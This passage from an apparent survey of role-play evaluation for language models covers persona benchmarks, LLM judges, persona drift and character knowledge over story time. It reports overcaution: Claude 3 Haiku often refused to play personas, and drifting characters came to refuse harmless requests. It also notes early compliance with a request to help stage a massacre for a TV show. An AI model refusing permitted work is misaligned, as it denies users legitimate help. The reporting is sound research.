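A simple way to measure a character's personality is to have the model fill in a questionnaire, rating statements such as "I am talkative" from 1 to 5. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, tested this method on 500 chatbots designed to have different personalities. The chatbots' self-ratings correlated only weakly with the personalities people perceived when talking to them.

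InCharacter replaces the questionnaire with an interview. The interviewer turns each statement into an open question, and the character answers in its own words. If asked whether he talks a lot, Severus Snape might reply that he speaks when there is something worth saying. An LLM judge then scores the answers. In option conversion, the judge translates each answer into a choice on the original scale, so Snape's reply might become a 2. In expert rating, the judge reads all the answers about one trait and rates the character on it as a psychologist would.

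*InCharacter* compares a character's questionnaire results with how people see that character. The best systems in 2023 reached 80.7% accuracy, and CoSER 70B later reached 75.80%. The lower score does not show that characters got worse, because the software lets researchers choose the questionnaire, the judge and the scoring method, and published figures may differ in all three.

An interview lets a character answer in its own voice, which a rating from 1 to 5 does not. But the interviewer still asks the character to describe its own habits, and characters can describe themselves accurately and then act differently. *PsyPlay* instead assesses the personality that comes through in conversation about other subjects. A judge that recognises a famous character such as Snape may also give him the personality it already associates with him. Models rely on famous names in a similar way when they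 play characters, which Peng and Chen studied by hiding the names.

### Questions written for the persona

RoleBench and InCharacter work only for characters that someone has already studied. PersonaGym accepts any description. GPT-4o chooses suitable settings from a list of 150 and writes ten questions for each of five tasks:

- choosing an action in a given situation
- explaining an action
- speaking as the persona would
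- answering direct questions about itself
- responding to provocation without being toxic

A language model then writes a sample reply to each question for every score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B grade the real reply using these samples and a rubric, and the system averages their grades.

In one test item, the persona is a 36-year-old Australian environmental lawyer in a courtroom. Llama 2 13B received 4.5 from both the automatic judges and human raters, which Samuel and colleagues attribute to its references to Indigenous peoples and its Australian colloquialisms. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B used less local detail and scored 4.0. The example shows that the judges notice details of the persona, but it also suggests that a model could score well with a caricature, since real lawyers tend to avoid slang in court.

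Samuel and colleagues later added newer models to the results. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first at 4.51, and GPT-4.1 tied with the much smaller Llama 3 8B at 4.49. Claude 3 Haiku came last at 3.64 because it often refused to play a persona, replying that it was an AI assistant. It refused 2.6 times as often as the other nine models combined.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are not necessarily better at playing personas. The scores support another explanation at least as well: the models scored too close to the top of the scale for the test to separate them clearly. Eight of the ten finished between 4.36 and 4.51, partly because of the toxicity task, where several scored 4.96. A model can do well on that task by being polite, whatever the persona, so Claude 3 Haiku scored 4.94 on it while failing at much of the rest. On the average of the other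 four tasks, Llama 3 8B comes first at 4.43, just 0.01 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the two judges is also a Llama model, which may have raised Llama 3 8B's score.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) criticises PersonaGym for measuring whether a persona stays consistent on the surface, rather than whether the model can predict what the person would do. PersonaGym does have characters choose actions, but each action is scored only on whether a person of that description would logically take it. Many different actions could be plausible for a lawyer, for example, and PersonaGym has no record of a real choice to compare them with.

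### Acting out whole scenes

CoSER takes its scenes from novels. For each conversation, the dataset gives the situation and the characters' profiles and motives, and separates what the characters say from what they do and think. In the test, the model receives the setting and plays every character in turn. An LLM judge then compares the new scene with the one in the book.

The judge does not give an overall grade. It lists specific flaws and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5. It does this separately for four qualities, which are how human the characters seem, how faithful they are, how good the story is, and how closely it follows the original. The score for each quality is

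100 − 5 × (total severity − 0.3 × number of turns)

limited to the range from 0 to 100. The allowance for turns is there because a longer scene has more places for flaws.

Suppose a model acts out Valjean's courtroom scene in ten turns. The judge scoring the scene finds that Valjean hires a lawyer instead of confessing (severity 5) and that he talks like a modern therapist (severity 2). The total severity is 7 and the allowance is 3, so the scene scores 80 for fidelity. A human editor might well score it lower, because hiring a lawyer instead of confessing changes who Valjean is.

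When the judge lists flaws instead of giving a grade, a fluent reply no longer earns a high mark by default, and a developer can read the list and dispute individual items. The judge also has access to the original scene, so it doesn't have to recall the plot. But the total depends on how many flaws the judge lists, so a stricter judge would lower every model's score, and scores from papers with different judges are not comparable. As with LifeChoice, comparison with the book can also penalize a scene that departs from the original but is still in character.

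When CoSER appeared in 2025, its 70-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4o on this test and on three others. Both are now old models.

PersonaArena tests how well a model plays ordinary people in generated scenes. Shi and colleagues started from a public collection of more than 681,000 blog posts by more than 19,000 writers. They had a language model replace names and addresses and infer each writer's background, personality, values, interests and experiences. Another model invents a social situation around one of these personas, with two or three other characters. The model under test plays the main character. Qwen3-32B plays the others and manages the scene, which ends once it has shown enough of the persona.

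That stopping rule partly conflicts with Peng and Shang's definition, which doesn't require a person to mention interests or values that nobody has asked about. The rule favours scenes in which people reveal a lot about themselves, though it is not itself a score.

Three LLM judges grade each scene on eight qualities, including knowledge, behaviour and emotional expression. If they disagree strongly about one of them, each submits its reasons and evidence, and GPT-4o-mini decides. These are some of the averages, published in May 2026:

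| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.81 |
| Mistral-small3.2 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 3.74 |
| Grok-3 | 3.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.09 |

Qwen3-32B and Mistral-small3.2 are also two of the three judges, and both finished ahead of GPT-4o. Qwen3-32B also generated the lines that its main character was answering. The debate between judges does not remove the problem of models judging their own output, because it starts only when the judges disagree. With ten personas per run, the small gaps near the top of the table mean little.

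The larger gaps are more informative. Within the Qwen3 family, the score rose with every increase in model size, from 3.09 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 3.28, 3.36, 3.59 and 3.81. This is evidence that size matters for role-play, and it supports the view that PersonaGym's scores bunch together because its questions are too easy.

*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (early 2025) tested 24 models on six role-playing benchmarks. It found that writing out reasoning before a reply could lower scores, and concluded that models trained to reason were unsuitable for role-play. PersonaArena shows no such drop among small models. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model trained to reason, scored 3.35, almost the same as Llama 3.1 8B. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which routinely reason.

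### Whether judges agree with people

Nearly all of these scores depend on LLM judges. For PersonaGym, Samuel and colleagues had five people grade 1,500 replies from three models using the same rubric as the judges. The average rank correlation between human and automatic scores was 0.75. The five people also agreed well with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

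The correlations behind the average vary widely. With Llama 2 70B, the correlation reached 0.85 for choosing an action but only 0.40 for direct questions about the persona. The three models were GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, and their replies varied more in quality than those of newer models. A judge that can separate good replies from poor ones may still be unable to rank several good ones.

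In one case, three models played a 22-year-old writer from London describing a work of art. The judges gave the replies 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while people gave them 2, 2 and 3, preferring the reply that the judges scored lowest. The people expected British expressions and a writer's vocabulary, while the judges gave high scores for fluent prose alone.

Zhou and colleagues argue in *PersonaEval* (2025) that a model can't judge how well a character is played unless it can tell which character is speaking. They tested this skill on human-written dialogue from novels, scripts and video transcripts. The best model identified the speaker correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

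This objection is serious but not decisive. A judge grading a role-play normally knows which character is supposed to be speaking and has the profile, which makes its task easier than identifying a speaker from context. But the profile may also lead the judge to see the character in any competent reply. The result also applies to the models of 2025, and models with better reading comprehension have appeared since.

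A single grade can also hide lapses in a long reply. Odo might be gruff for nine sentences and then ask how else he can assist, and the average would still look in character. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) uses GPT-4o to score each sentence separately for a personality trait, ignoring sentences that show no personality. To check the scores, six people compared 250 pairs of sentences and chose the sentence in each pair that expressed the trait more strongly. Sentence-level scores can reveal Odo's lapse, but they are less suited to traits that emerge only over a whole reply, such as a habit of changing the subject.

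### Separate dimensions instead of one grade

In August 2026, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, proposed a framework called PRISM that divides the judgement itself. It has no connection with the PRISM dataset of user preferences that Kirk and colleagues collected. The framework scores three dimensions of a reply:

- *Task framing* is what the speaker is trying to do.
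- *Interpersonal stance* is how the speaker treats the other person.
- *Linguistic style* is how the speaker puts things into words.

For each dimension, the judge receives three descriptions. For a highly agreeable persona, for example, the stance descriptions are warm and accommodating (A), unclear or mixed (B), and blunt (C). The system reads the judge's probability of choosing each letter, without having it write an answer, and rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. It then averages the probability of A over the three dimensions.

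Suppose Odo tells a guest, "Certainly! I would be delighted to offer you our last room, payable in advance." He is doing what he should, so task framing might score 0.9. Stance might score only 0.1 because he is far too warm, and style 0.2 because he sounds too polished. The average is then 0.4. A judge asked for one grade could easily give this reply a 4 out of 5 because it is helpful and fluent. PRISM gives it a lower score and shows where it went wrong.

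Li and colleagues tested judges on sets of replies in which one fits the persona and the others do not. In one example, a user tells Pinocchio, who is innocent and adventurous, that they saw only a deer and some birds on a walk in the forest. In the right reply, Pinocchio finds magic in ordinary animals. In one of the wrong replies, he says that watching wildlife can be "a serene experience". In the hardest set, each wrong pairing involves a different trait at the same level, such as high extraversion instead of high agreeableness.

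The table gives results for that hardest set. The middle column counts a success only if the right pairing scores higher than all the wrong ones. The last column compares pairings two at a time and gives half credit for a tie.

| Judge | Beats every wrong pairing | Compared two at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, one grade | 3.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 60.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, one grade | 36.5% | 71.7% |
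| Qwen 2.5, PRISM | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4, one grade after considering the three dimensions | 46.6% | 79.1% |
| People, on a sample of 50 sets | 75.0% | 90.5% |

Li and colleagues emphasise that a small open model using PRISM beats GPT-5.4. Its lead in the middle column is 22 points, but this shrinks to less than two when ties earn half credit. The middle column treats a tie as a failure. A judge that can only answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 often gives two replies the same grade, whereas PRISM's probabilities almost never tie.

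On an easier set, where the wrong pairing uses the opposite trait, the published figures imply that GPT-5.4 tied on 3% of cases and never preferred the wrong pairing. Qwen 2.5 with PRISM preferred it 2.4% of the time. PRISM clearly improves weaker judges and gives a finer scale, but there is only weak evidence that it makes them better than GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues could not run PRISM on GPT-5.4 in the same way because it needs the probabilities behind a model's answer.

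People remain about ten points ahead of the best judge on the hardest set, even with half credit for ties. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. In one example, a friend has helped a writer finish a book. The agreeable and extraverted replies both thank the friend warmly, and the extraverted one also offers to pay for dinner. The extraverted reply counts as wrong for an agreeable writer, although a person can be both agreeable and extraverted. The three people who rated these sets agreed only moderately.

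Single grades also make published scores harder to compare. Moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale noticeably changed how well the same judge separated right replies from wrong ones. PRISM's results varied less from one judge model to another.

Li and colleagues also checked whether PRISM correctly identifies what is wrong with a reply. Three people marked which dimensions each of 450 replies violated. In 63% to 75% of cases, depending on the dataset, the dimension that PRISM scored lowest was among those they had marked. The lowest score can therefore suggest where a developer should look first, but it can't replace reading the reply.

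PRISM measures a character's aim, stance and style, but it doesn't check facts. Suppose Odo, a widower, calls the tax robbery and adds that his wife says so every morning. His aim, stance and style could all fit the profile, and he would score close to 1. Peng and Shang's method would catch the mistake, because it checks the reply against the statement that he is a widower.

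## Staying in character over long conversations and story time

Most of these tests score one reply or one scene, but a player may talk to Odo for weeks. Over that time, the model has to avoid persona drift, the gradual loss of an assigned persona. Some applications also need a character as he was at one point in his story. For example, Valjean on the night before the trial does not know how it will end, and he is no longer the bitter man who stole the bishop's silver. The usual mistake in a long conversation is to change a character when nothing has happened to him, but a model portraying him at different points in a story can also fail to change him after events that should.

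### A hundred rounds of conversation

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in dialogues of just over 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. It tested seven models, ranging from small versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight characters from RoleBench, including Gaston, Michael Scott and HAL 9000, and also answered with no persona as a baseline.

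Holding a new long conversation for every test question would have cost too much, so they reused a few dialogues:

1. The model holds a long dialogue in character. In one kind, the user interviews the character about childhood, hobbies and beliefs. In the other, the user wants ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, with requests taken from the PRISM dataset of user preferences.
2. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no rounds at all to the full length.
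3. They place each of these openings before the same standard test questions and score the answers.

Since the questions stay the same, a change in the answers must come from the conversation before them.

Fidelity fell on all three of the study's measures: knowledge of the character's background, style, and avoiding remarks such as "as a language model". It fell further in the task dialogues than in the interviews. The characters' personality scores also moved away from their correct values and towards those of the same model with no persona. Words such as "Magnificent" distinguished Gaston's replies at the start, but the number of word patterns that distinguished characters from the baseline had dropped by 41% by the end. Larger models lost less fidelity, but even the largest lost some.

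The models were therefore returning to the default Assistant, whereas Lu and colleagues saw models drift away from the Assistant persona in emotional and philosophical conversations. Not all personas fade, since those in *ANIMASK* stayed present.

Playing a character also made the models worse at following instructions, as Ji and colleagues found with professional roles. In the interview dialogues, answers to general requests improved until they matched the baseline, but only because the persona was fading.

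Early in the dialogues, the characters answered more harmful requests than the baseline did and also refused more harmless ones. As the dialogues grew longer, they refused more of the harmful requests, and after long interviews they also refused more harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped with staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused "even for a fictional TV show". A refusal can also be in character, as when Gemini's Juno MacGuff would not give out Minnie Mouse's address because she was "not some Disney character's personal assistant".

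An LLM judge scored most of the answers. One of the researchers rated 250 of the same items, and overall agreement with the judge was substantial (kappa 0.65). Kappa was 0.96 for refusals, but 0.44 for questions about the character and only 0.12 for general instructions, partly because both answers in a pair were often equally good. This makes the results on refusals much more reliable than those on general instructions. Better evidence for the loss in instruction-following comes from a separate test scored by a program, in which the characters also did worse than the baseline in most rounds.

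The user's messages were fixed in advance, and the task dialogues jump between unrelated topics, such as the existence of God and porridge. A real player would respond to what Odo says and keep mentioning the inn, which might help him stay in character longer. But fidelity also fell in the interviews, which are closer to role-play.

### Slowing the drift

The persona stayed in the system prompt throughout these dialogues, so the models could still read it. One hypothesis is that a model pays less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows. If so, repeating the persona later in the conversation should help.

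*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

| Remedy | Score at the first rating | Score at the last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
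|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22% to 27% |
| Full persona repeated | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35% to 38% |
| Instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the second rating, when the remedies could begin to work. Intervening only after the score had fallen was no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule.

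In the most successful remedy, a separate model compared each symptom's current rating with its first and wrote a short instruction to correct the difference. The same 18 ratings were used to measure success, so the remedy in effect targeted the test itself. The judges also saw only four messages at a time, so a student who moves on to a subject where the symptoms don't come up will score lower without having lost the persona. A similar remedy for Odo might make him complain about taxes every few minutes. Repeating the full profile is less effective but less likely to produce a caricature.

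Shortening the conversation may not reverse persona drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined the default Assistant persona in long coding sessions with 23 frontier models. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably undo the drift, but a prompt restating the persona restored the Assistant's usual manner.

Training can also reduce drift. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, worked with simulated patients, students and chat partners. Untrained models often had a depressed patient recover completely after a few messages. The researchers defined three measures, all scored by an LLM judge:

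- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that agree with the persona in the prompt.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies that contradict nothing the character said earlier.
- Question-and-answer consistency checks whether the conversation so far implies the same answers about the character as the persona does.

They used the first measure as the reward and trained Llama 3.1 8B on whole conversations. Training raised its score on that measure by 58.5% for chat partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. The score stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

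These gains are large, but the reward and the main test are the same measure. The human raters who checked the measures agreed only weakly with each other (average kappa 0.30), so even people find it hard to tell when a character has become inconsistent.

### What the character cannot know yet

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school that mentions his wife, Ginny Weasley, whom he marries years later. The dataset has 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, and each question is set at a particular moment in the character's story. Some questions are about later events, some are about earlier events that the character either witnessed or missed, and others test general knowledge of the past. Some of the general-knowledge questions contain a false premise, such as asking Harry how he joined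 a school house he doesn't belong to.

An LLM judge received a note on what the character should know and marked each answer right or wrong. These are GPT-4o's results on a sample of 600 questions:

| Method | Later events | Events the character missed | Events the character witnessed | General past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to mention the future | 46.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% | 65.5% |
| The same, with passages from earlier in the story | 51.0% | 74.0% | 92.0% | 74.5% |
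| The same passages, with checks on time and place | 95.5% | 89.0% | 86.0% | 79.5% |

Limiting the passages to earlier chapters barely helped with later events, probably because GPT-4o had learned the whole series in training. In Narrative-Experts, the method in the last row, the model first identifies which book and chapter a question refers to. If the event is still in the future, the system adds a note telling the character not to answer. Otherwise, it checks whether the character was there. These checks are sometimes wrong, which explains the small drop in performance on events the character did witness.

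This works when a question points to an event, but in open conversation a character can reveal later events unprompted. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) gives an example from an interactive version of *Toy Story*. Before any toy had heard of Buzz Lightyear, the narrator wrote that "no sight or sound" revealed his presence, which was true but gave away his name.

Some newer models are good at keeping secrets. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) puts the secret in the prompt. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish has to report what they said. Each scene is paired with a matching scene that has a different secret. To remove the effect of lucky guesses, the paper subtracts how often replies mention the paired scene's secret from how often they mention the right one.

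When a secret was spoken in a language the character did not know, eleven open models leaked it at a rate 67 points above guessing. When the character could not hear the secret, the rate was 72 points above guessing. Most of these models could correctly state what the character had heard and understood, but they still used the secret. Five of six proprietary models rarely did, and GPT-6 Sol never exceeded one point. However, good behaviour could depend on trivial details. Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene description changed.

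Giving the model only what the character perceives stopped these leaks. A developer can do the same for Odo, whose secrets exist only in the game's files. This is not enough for Harry Potter, because the model learned the later books in training, and editing the prompt cannot remove that knowledge.

### Values that change with the story

TimeChara treats personality as constant, so a fifth-year Harry with the right memories but a first-year's outlook could pass its test. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether his choices also change as the story progresses. In its main example, a school bully asks for help ten years later. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle, and accept later on.

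To build such questions, language models read a novel and identify changes in each character, such as Harry's move from punishing wrongdoers to forgiving them. They divide each change, called an arc, into phases and cite key events as evidence. Another model then writes a situation and the character's expected action and thoughts in every phase. Some situations come from the novel, some are new but set in its world, and some take place outside that world.

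The full dataset has 570 arcs and 4,854 questions about 87 characters in 19 novels. Song and colleagues ran their main test on five of the novels, after human annotators had approved 205 of the 223 proposed arcs. An LLM judge scored actions, reasoning and the overall course of change from 1 to 100. Two of the results show how much the context mattered:

| What the model received | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-8B |
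|---|---|---|
| Name and current chapter | 52.4 | 37.2 |
| TimeChara's prompt | 52.1 | 37.4 |
| Recent chapter summaries | 57.2 | 38.7 |
| Retrieved passages | 56.7 | 40.9 |
| LifeChoice's profile and memories | 57.7 | 39.8 |
| The character's arc up to this chapter | 62.4 | 43.1 |

The arc gave the best result for all six models, by 2.2 to 8.4 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the advantage was 0.5 points in scenes from the novel and 7.7 points in situations outside the novel's world, where there is no passage to retrieve.

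However, the same process produced both the arcs and the expected answers. A model told that Harry is now in a phase of "Empathic Forgiveness" has a strong hint about how to treat a bully. In a smaller test, the name of the arc and a label for the current phase gave two of three models nearly the whole benefit, with about a fortieth of the text. One line about the character's arc and current phase may therefore be enough in a prompt. It also means that the scores partly measure whether a model can follow that line.

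The arcs are open to dispute. Song and colleagues place Harry's forgiving phase in the fifth book, but at the end of that book he tries to torture his godfather's killer and blames Snape for the death. They acknowledge that each arc is only one defensible reading.

The dataset also provides unusually good preference pairs. The chosen response is what the character would do in the current phase, and the rejected one is what they would do in a neighbouring phase. For example, both responses sound like Don Quixote, but only the chosen one sounds like the repentant Don Quixote of the final chapters. With the arc in its prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 50.0 before training, 57.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 60.2 after DPO on such pairs. Reinforcement learning with the scoring criteria as the reward raised the score to 68.2. But it rewarded each phase separately, and judges disagreed about whether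 the character's overall arc had improved.

### Drift or development

*PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stale-state failure" for cases where a character should have changed but has not. Its example is Chandler Bing in *Friends*, who fears commitment in the early seasons and later becomes a trusting husband. A model that has him mock commitment in a scene from his marriage makes this error, even though it gets his voice right.

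Their system stores facts such as a character's name and backstory permanently and lets everything else change at different speeds. Mood can change in any scene, and one decisive event can change a relationship. Personality and speaking style change only after evidence from at least 16 episodes, including six highly significant events. This prevents one odd conversation from altering a character's personality, but it fits poorly with stories in which a single event does so. In *Les Misérables*, one act of mercy by the bishop begins Valjean's transformation. Under this rule, he would stay bitter for most of the book.

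The system's idea that a lasting change needs a cause in the story is more useful than its exact numbers. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a patient who recovers after a few kind words, which are not such a cause. Months of good therapy would be a cause for slow improvement, but a reward that compares every line with the original persona penalises both recoveries. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may punish justified changes.

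The direction of a change also doesn't show whether a model is developing a character or losing it. Many characters grow kinder, calmer and more thoughtful, which also makes them more like the default Assistant. One of the personas that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used is the vampire Lestat, who develops in his profile from a selfish hedonist into someone more compassionate. If he becomes gentler over 100 rounds, their personality test cannot show whether he is following his profile or losing it. The loss is clear in other cases, such as when Lestat describes himself as "a safe and helpful AI assistant", which doesn't fit any stage of his story.

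None of these tests combines a long conversation with a character who is supposed to change during it. The studies of drift compare replies with a fixed persona, and ARCANE uses separate questions with no preceding conversation. ARCANE's score for change over time may also be too weak a measure. Putting DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers in the wrong order lowered it by only 1.3 to 6.3 points, so either the model's characters changed very little or the judge detected little of the change. To extend the test to conversations, someone would have to decide how a character should respond to events that aren't in the novel.

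A developer can still run a simple check on an invented character. Odo's profile says he is slow to warm to people, so by the fiftieth visit he should be friendlier to Wren. The developer can then send in a stranger. If Odo is friendly to Wren but gruff with the stranger, the visits have changed him in the way his profile suggests. If he is just as friendly to the stranger, he has drifted.

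## How the model's own tendencies show through the character

A character can keep his name, memories and manner for a hundred rounds and still make the same choices as the default Assistant. Tests of persona drift can miss this because they measure whether a portrayal weakens over time, and the model's own tendencies may shape a character from the first reply. To detect those tendencies, researchers need to know what the model would have done without the persona.

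### Removing the persona from a decision

*ANIMASK*, published in September 2026, makes this comparison inside simulated stories. The researchers used twenty English short stories from magazines and twenty unpublished Chinese drama scripts, after checking that none of the six models in the study could recall the texts. The procedure has six steps:

1. A language model freezes the story at a point 50% to 70% of the way through. The researchers keep the author's continuation for comparison and hide it from the characters.
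2. From the text before that point, the same model writes a card for each main character, with traits, relationships, secrets, memories and a current goal. It also lists processes already under way, such as a town's falling water supply.
3. One of the six models plays all the main characters. Another model decides who acts next and what follows from each action, but nothing directs the plot.
4. A referee model ends the replay when the central conflict or every goal is settled, or after two rounds in which nothing important changes.
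5. A judge model goes through the finished replay and lists the choices that had real consequences, up to three per round.
6. For each choice, the researchers replace the character's card with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and have the model decide again. It keeps the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far.

The judge labels each action as yield, hold, press, oppose or cross, depending on how hard the character pushes. "Press" covers ordinary means such as asking and negotiating, while "cross" covers force, threats, theft, deception and rule-breaking. The judge also reads the card and the situation, without seeing the action, and picks the label the persona calls for. It can add a neighbouring label if the card clearly supports one.

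For each decision, let I be the set of labels that suit the persona, y the label of the character's action, and y₀ the label of the action without the persona. Then

adherence = share of decisions where y is in I

efficacy = share of decisions where y is in I and y₀ differs from y

In one story, Lady Isolde Varne refuses to let two restorers leave her manor and orders them into separate rooms. Caspar Wick's card stresses solidarity, so the judge picks "oppose", and Caspar does refuse to leave his colleague. Without the card, the model has him walk towards the foyer as ordered while looking for exits, which counts as "press". The decision therefore adds to both adherence and efficacy. If he had also refused without the card, the decision would have added only to adherence.

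Suppose Caspar makes ten decisions. Eight suit his persona, but in six of those eight the model would have made a decision with the same label without the persona. His adherence is 0.8 and his efficacy is 0.2.

The real figures are close to this. The replays produced 3,846 decisions, and the main results cover the 2,824 made by characters who still knew their personas when interviewed during the story.

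| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Followed the persona's call to cross a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.07 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 0.18 | 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 79% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 87% |

By this measure, the persona changed the outcome of fewer than one in five choices. Most of the choices that fit the character were ones the model also made without a persona, since about three quarters of its choices without one already suited the character. Without a persona, the model was too cautious for the character in about one decision in six and too bold in one in ten.

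The researchers describe each decision as a product of two weights:

p(action | persona, history) ∝ q(action) × w(action)

Here q is how strongly the persona calls for an action, and w is how strongly the model tends to produce that action for any character. Suppose Isolde can wait, object or threaten, and her persona gives these actions weights of 1, 3 and 6. On those weights alone, she would threaten 60% of the time. If the model's own weights are 5, 3 and 1, the products are 5, 9 and 6, so she objects 45% of the time and threatens only 30%. If the model's weight for threats were zero, no description could make her threaten anyone, though she could still call herself ruthless in an interview.

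### How far to trust the comparison

The figure of one in five is a minimum. If Caspar has defied Isolde for twelve rounds, the model can continue that pattern from the story so far, even without his card. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of decisions the persona really changed lies between efficacy and adherence, or between 18% and 86% for DeepSeek. Random sampling can inflate the figure, because the model may choose differently on a second attempt even with the same card.

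Whole replays without cards avoid the problem of a shared history, but the researchers ran these only with GPT-5.5. None of the forty ended with a character achieving a goal. They also left the central conflict about half a point further from resolution, on a seven-point scale, than the replays with personas did. So the personas made GPT-5.5's characters act slightly more decisively.

The replays with personas also tended to stall. The author resolves the central conflict in 39 of the 40 original stories, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one of the originals, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin. In all six models' replays, she neither accepts nor refuses it.

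Some of this stalling may come from the experiment itself. The acting prompt says that "caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting, or de-escalation are all acceptable" when they suit the character, and it warns against adding drama. None of the simulated characters tries to steer the story towards an ending, as an author would. Human actors improvising under the same instructions might stall too, but the study didn't include any for comparison.

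The evidence that models put a ceiling on behaviour is also weaker than it looks. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% when the persona called for pressing on. But "cross" is the top of the scale, so any mismatch there must be milder. Characters crossed a line 80% of the time when the persona called for it, but yielded only 67% of the time when the persona called for that. The models may therefore shift behaviour towards the middle of the scale from both ends. Labelling errors would have a similar effect, because "press" is by far the most common label, and even the human annotators agreed only moderately about which label a persona called for (kappa 0.51).

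Across all the characters, interview scores for traits hardly correlated with efficacy (between −0.22 and 0.09, depending on the model). Most characters scored above 90, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. But even Isolde, who scored 100 in every interview, backed down at a moment when her persona called for force.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

A model's caution should most weaken its portrayal of characters who often behave badly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang et al., 2025) tested this with the Moral RolePlay benchmark, which uses 800 characters from CoSER's scenes, 200 at each of four moral levels assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt describes the model as an expert actor and gives it the character's profile and the scene.

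| Moral level | Example or description | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Jean Valjean, deciding whether to save the stranger | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Means well but may use questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Put their own interests first without necessarily wishing harm | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

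As in CoSER, an LLM judge deducts 1 to 5 points for each lapse. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the deductions, M is the largest one, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. Suppose a character speaks four times and receives deductions of 2 and 3. Then D is 5 and M is 3, so the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

One extra deduction point lowers the score by at least half a point, so the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains amounts to about one more minor lapse per character. Most of the gap, 0.43 points, appears between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. Making a character selfish seems to cause a model more trouble than going further and making it evil.

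In one scene, from a fantasy novel, the scheming queen Maeve faces the suspicious king Erawan. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations and lost 8 points in deductions. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats, in which the characters were hostile but no longer cunning, and lost 16 points.

Yi and colleagues also averaged the deductions by trait. Among villains, hypocrisy (3.55) and deceit (3.54) had among the highest averages, which fits the idea that models have trouble with dishonest characters. But loyal villains averaged 3.74, and loyal paragons averaged 3.43, slightly more than cruel villains (3.33). Loyalty and deceit both depend on how a character treats particular people, which may be harder for a model to track than bravery or cruelty.

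The paper's model ranking is poor evidence for its claim that models with strong safety training, such as the Claude family, have the most trouble playing villains, because the models differ in much besides safety training. The scores also fit the claim only partly. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.75 points between paragons and villains, but Grok 4 Fast's fell by 0.72, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than every Claude model on villains.

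### Fame, format and moral disposition

Heroes and villains in novels can differ in fame and in how fully their profiles describe them. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, tried to separate these influences. They described 211 characters using the same 38 fields, such as goals, morality, skills and relationships. They took 109 characters from well-known films, series, anime and games, and generated the other 102 with language models. GPT-4o classified about half of each group as moral and half as immoral.

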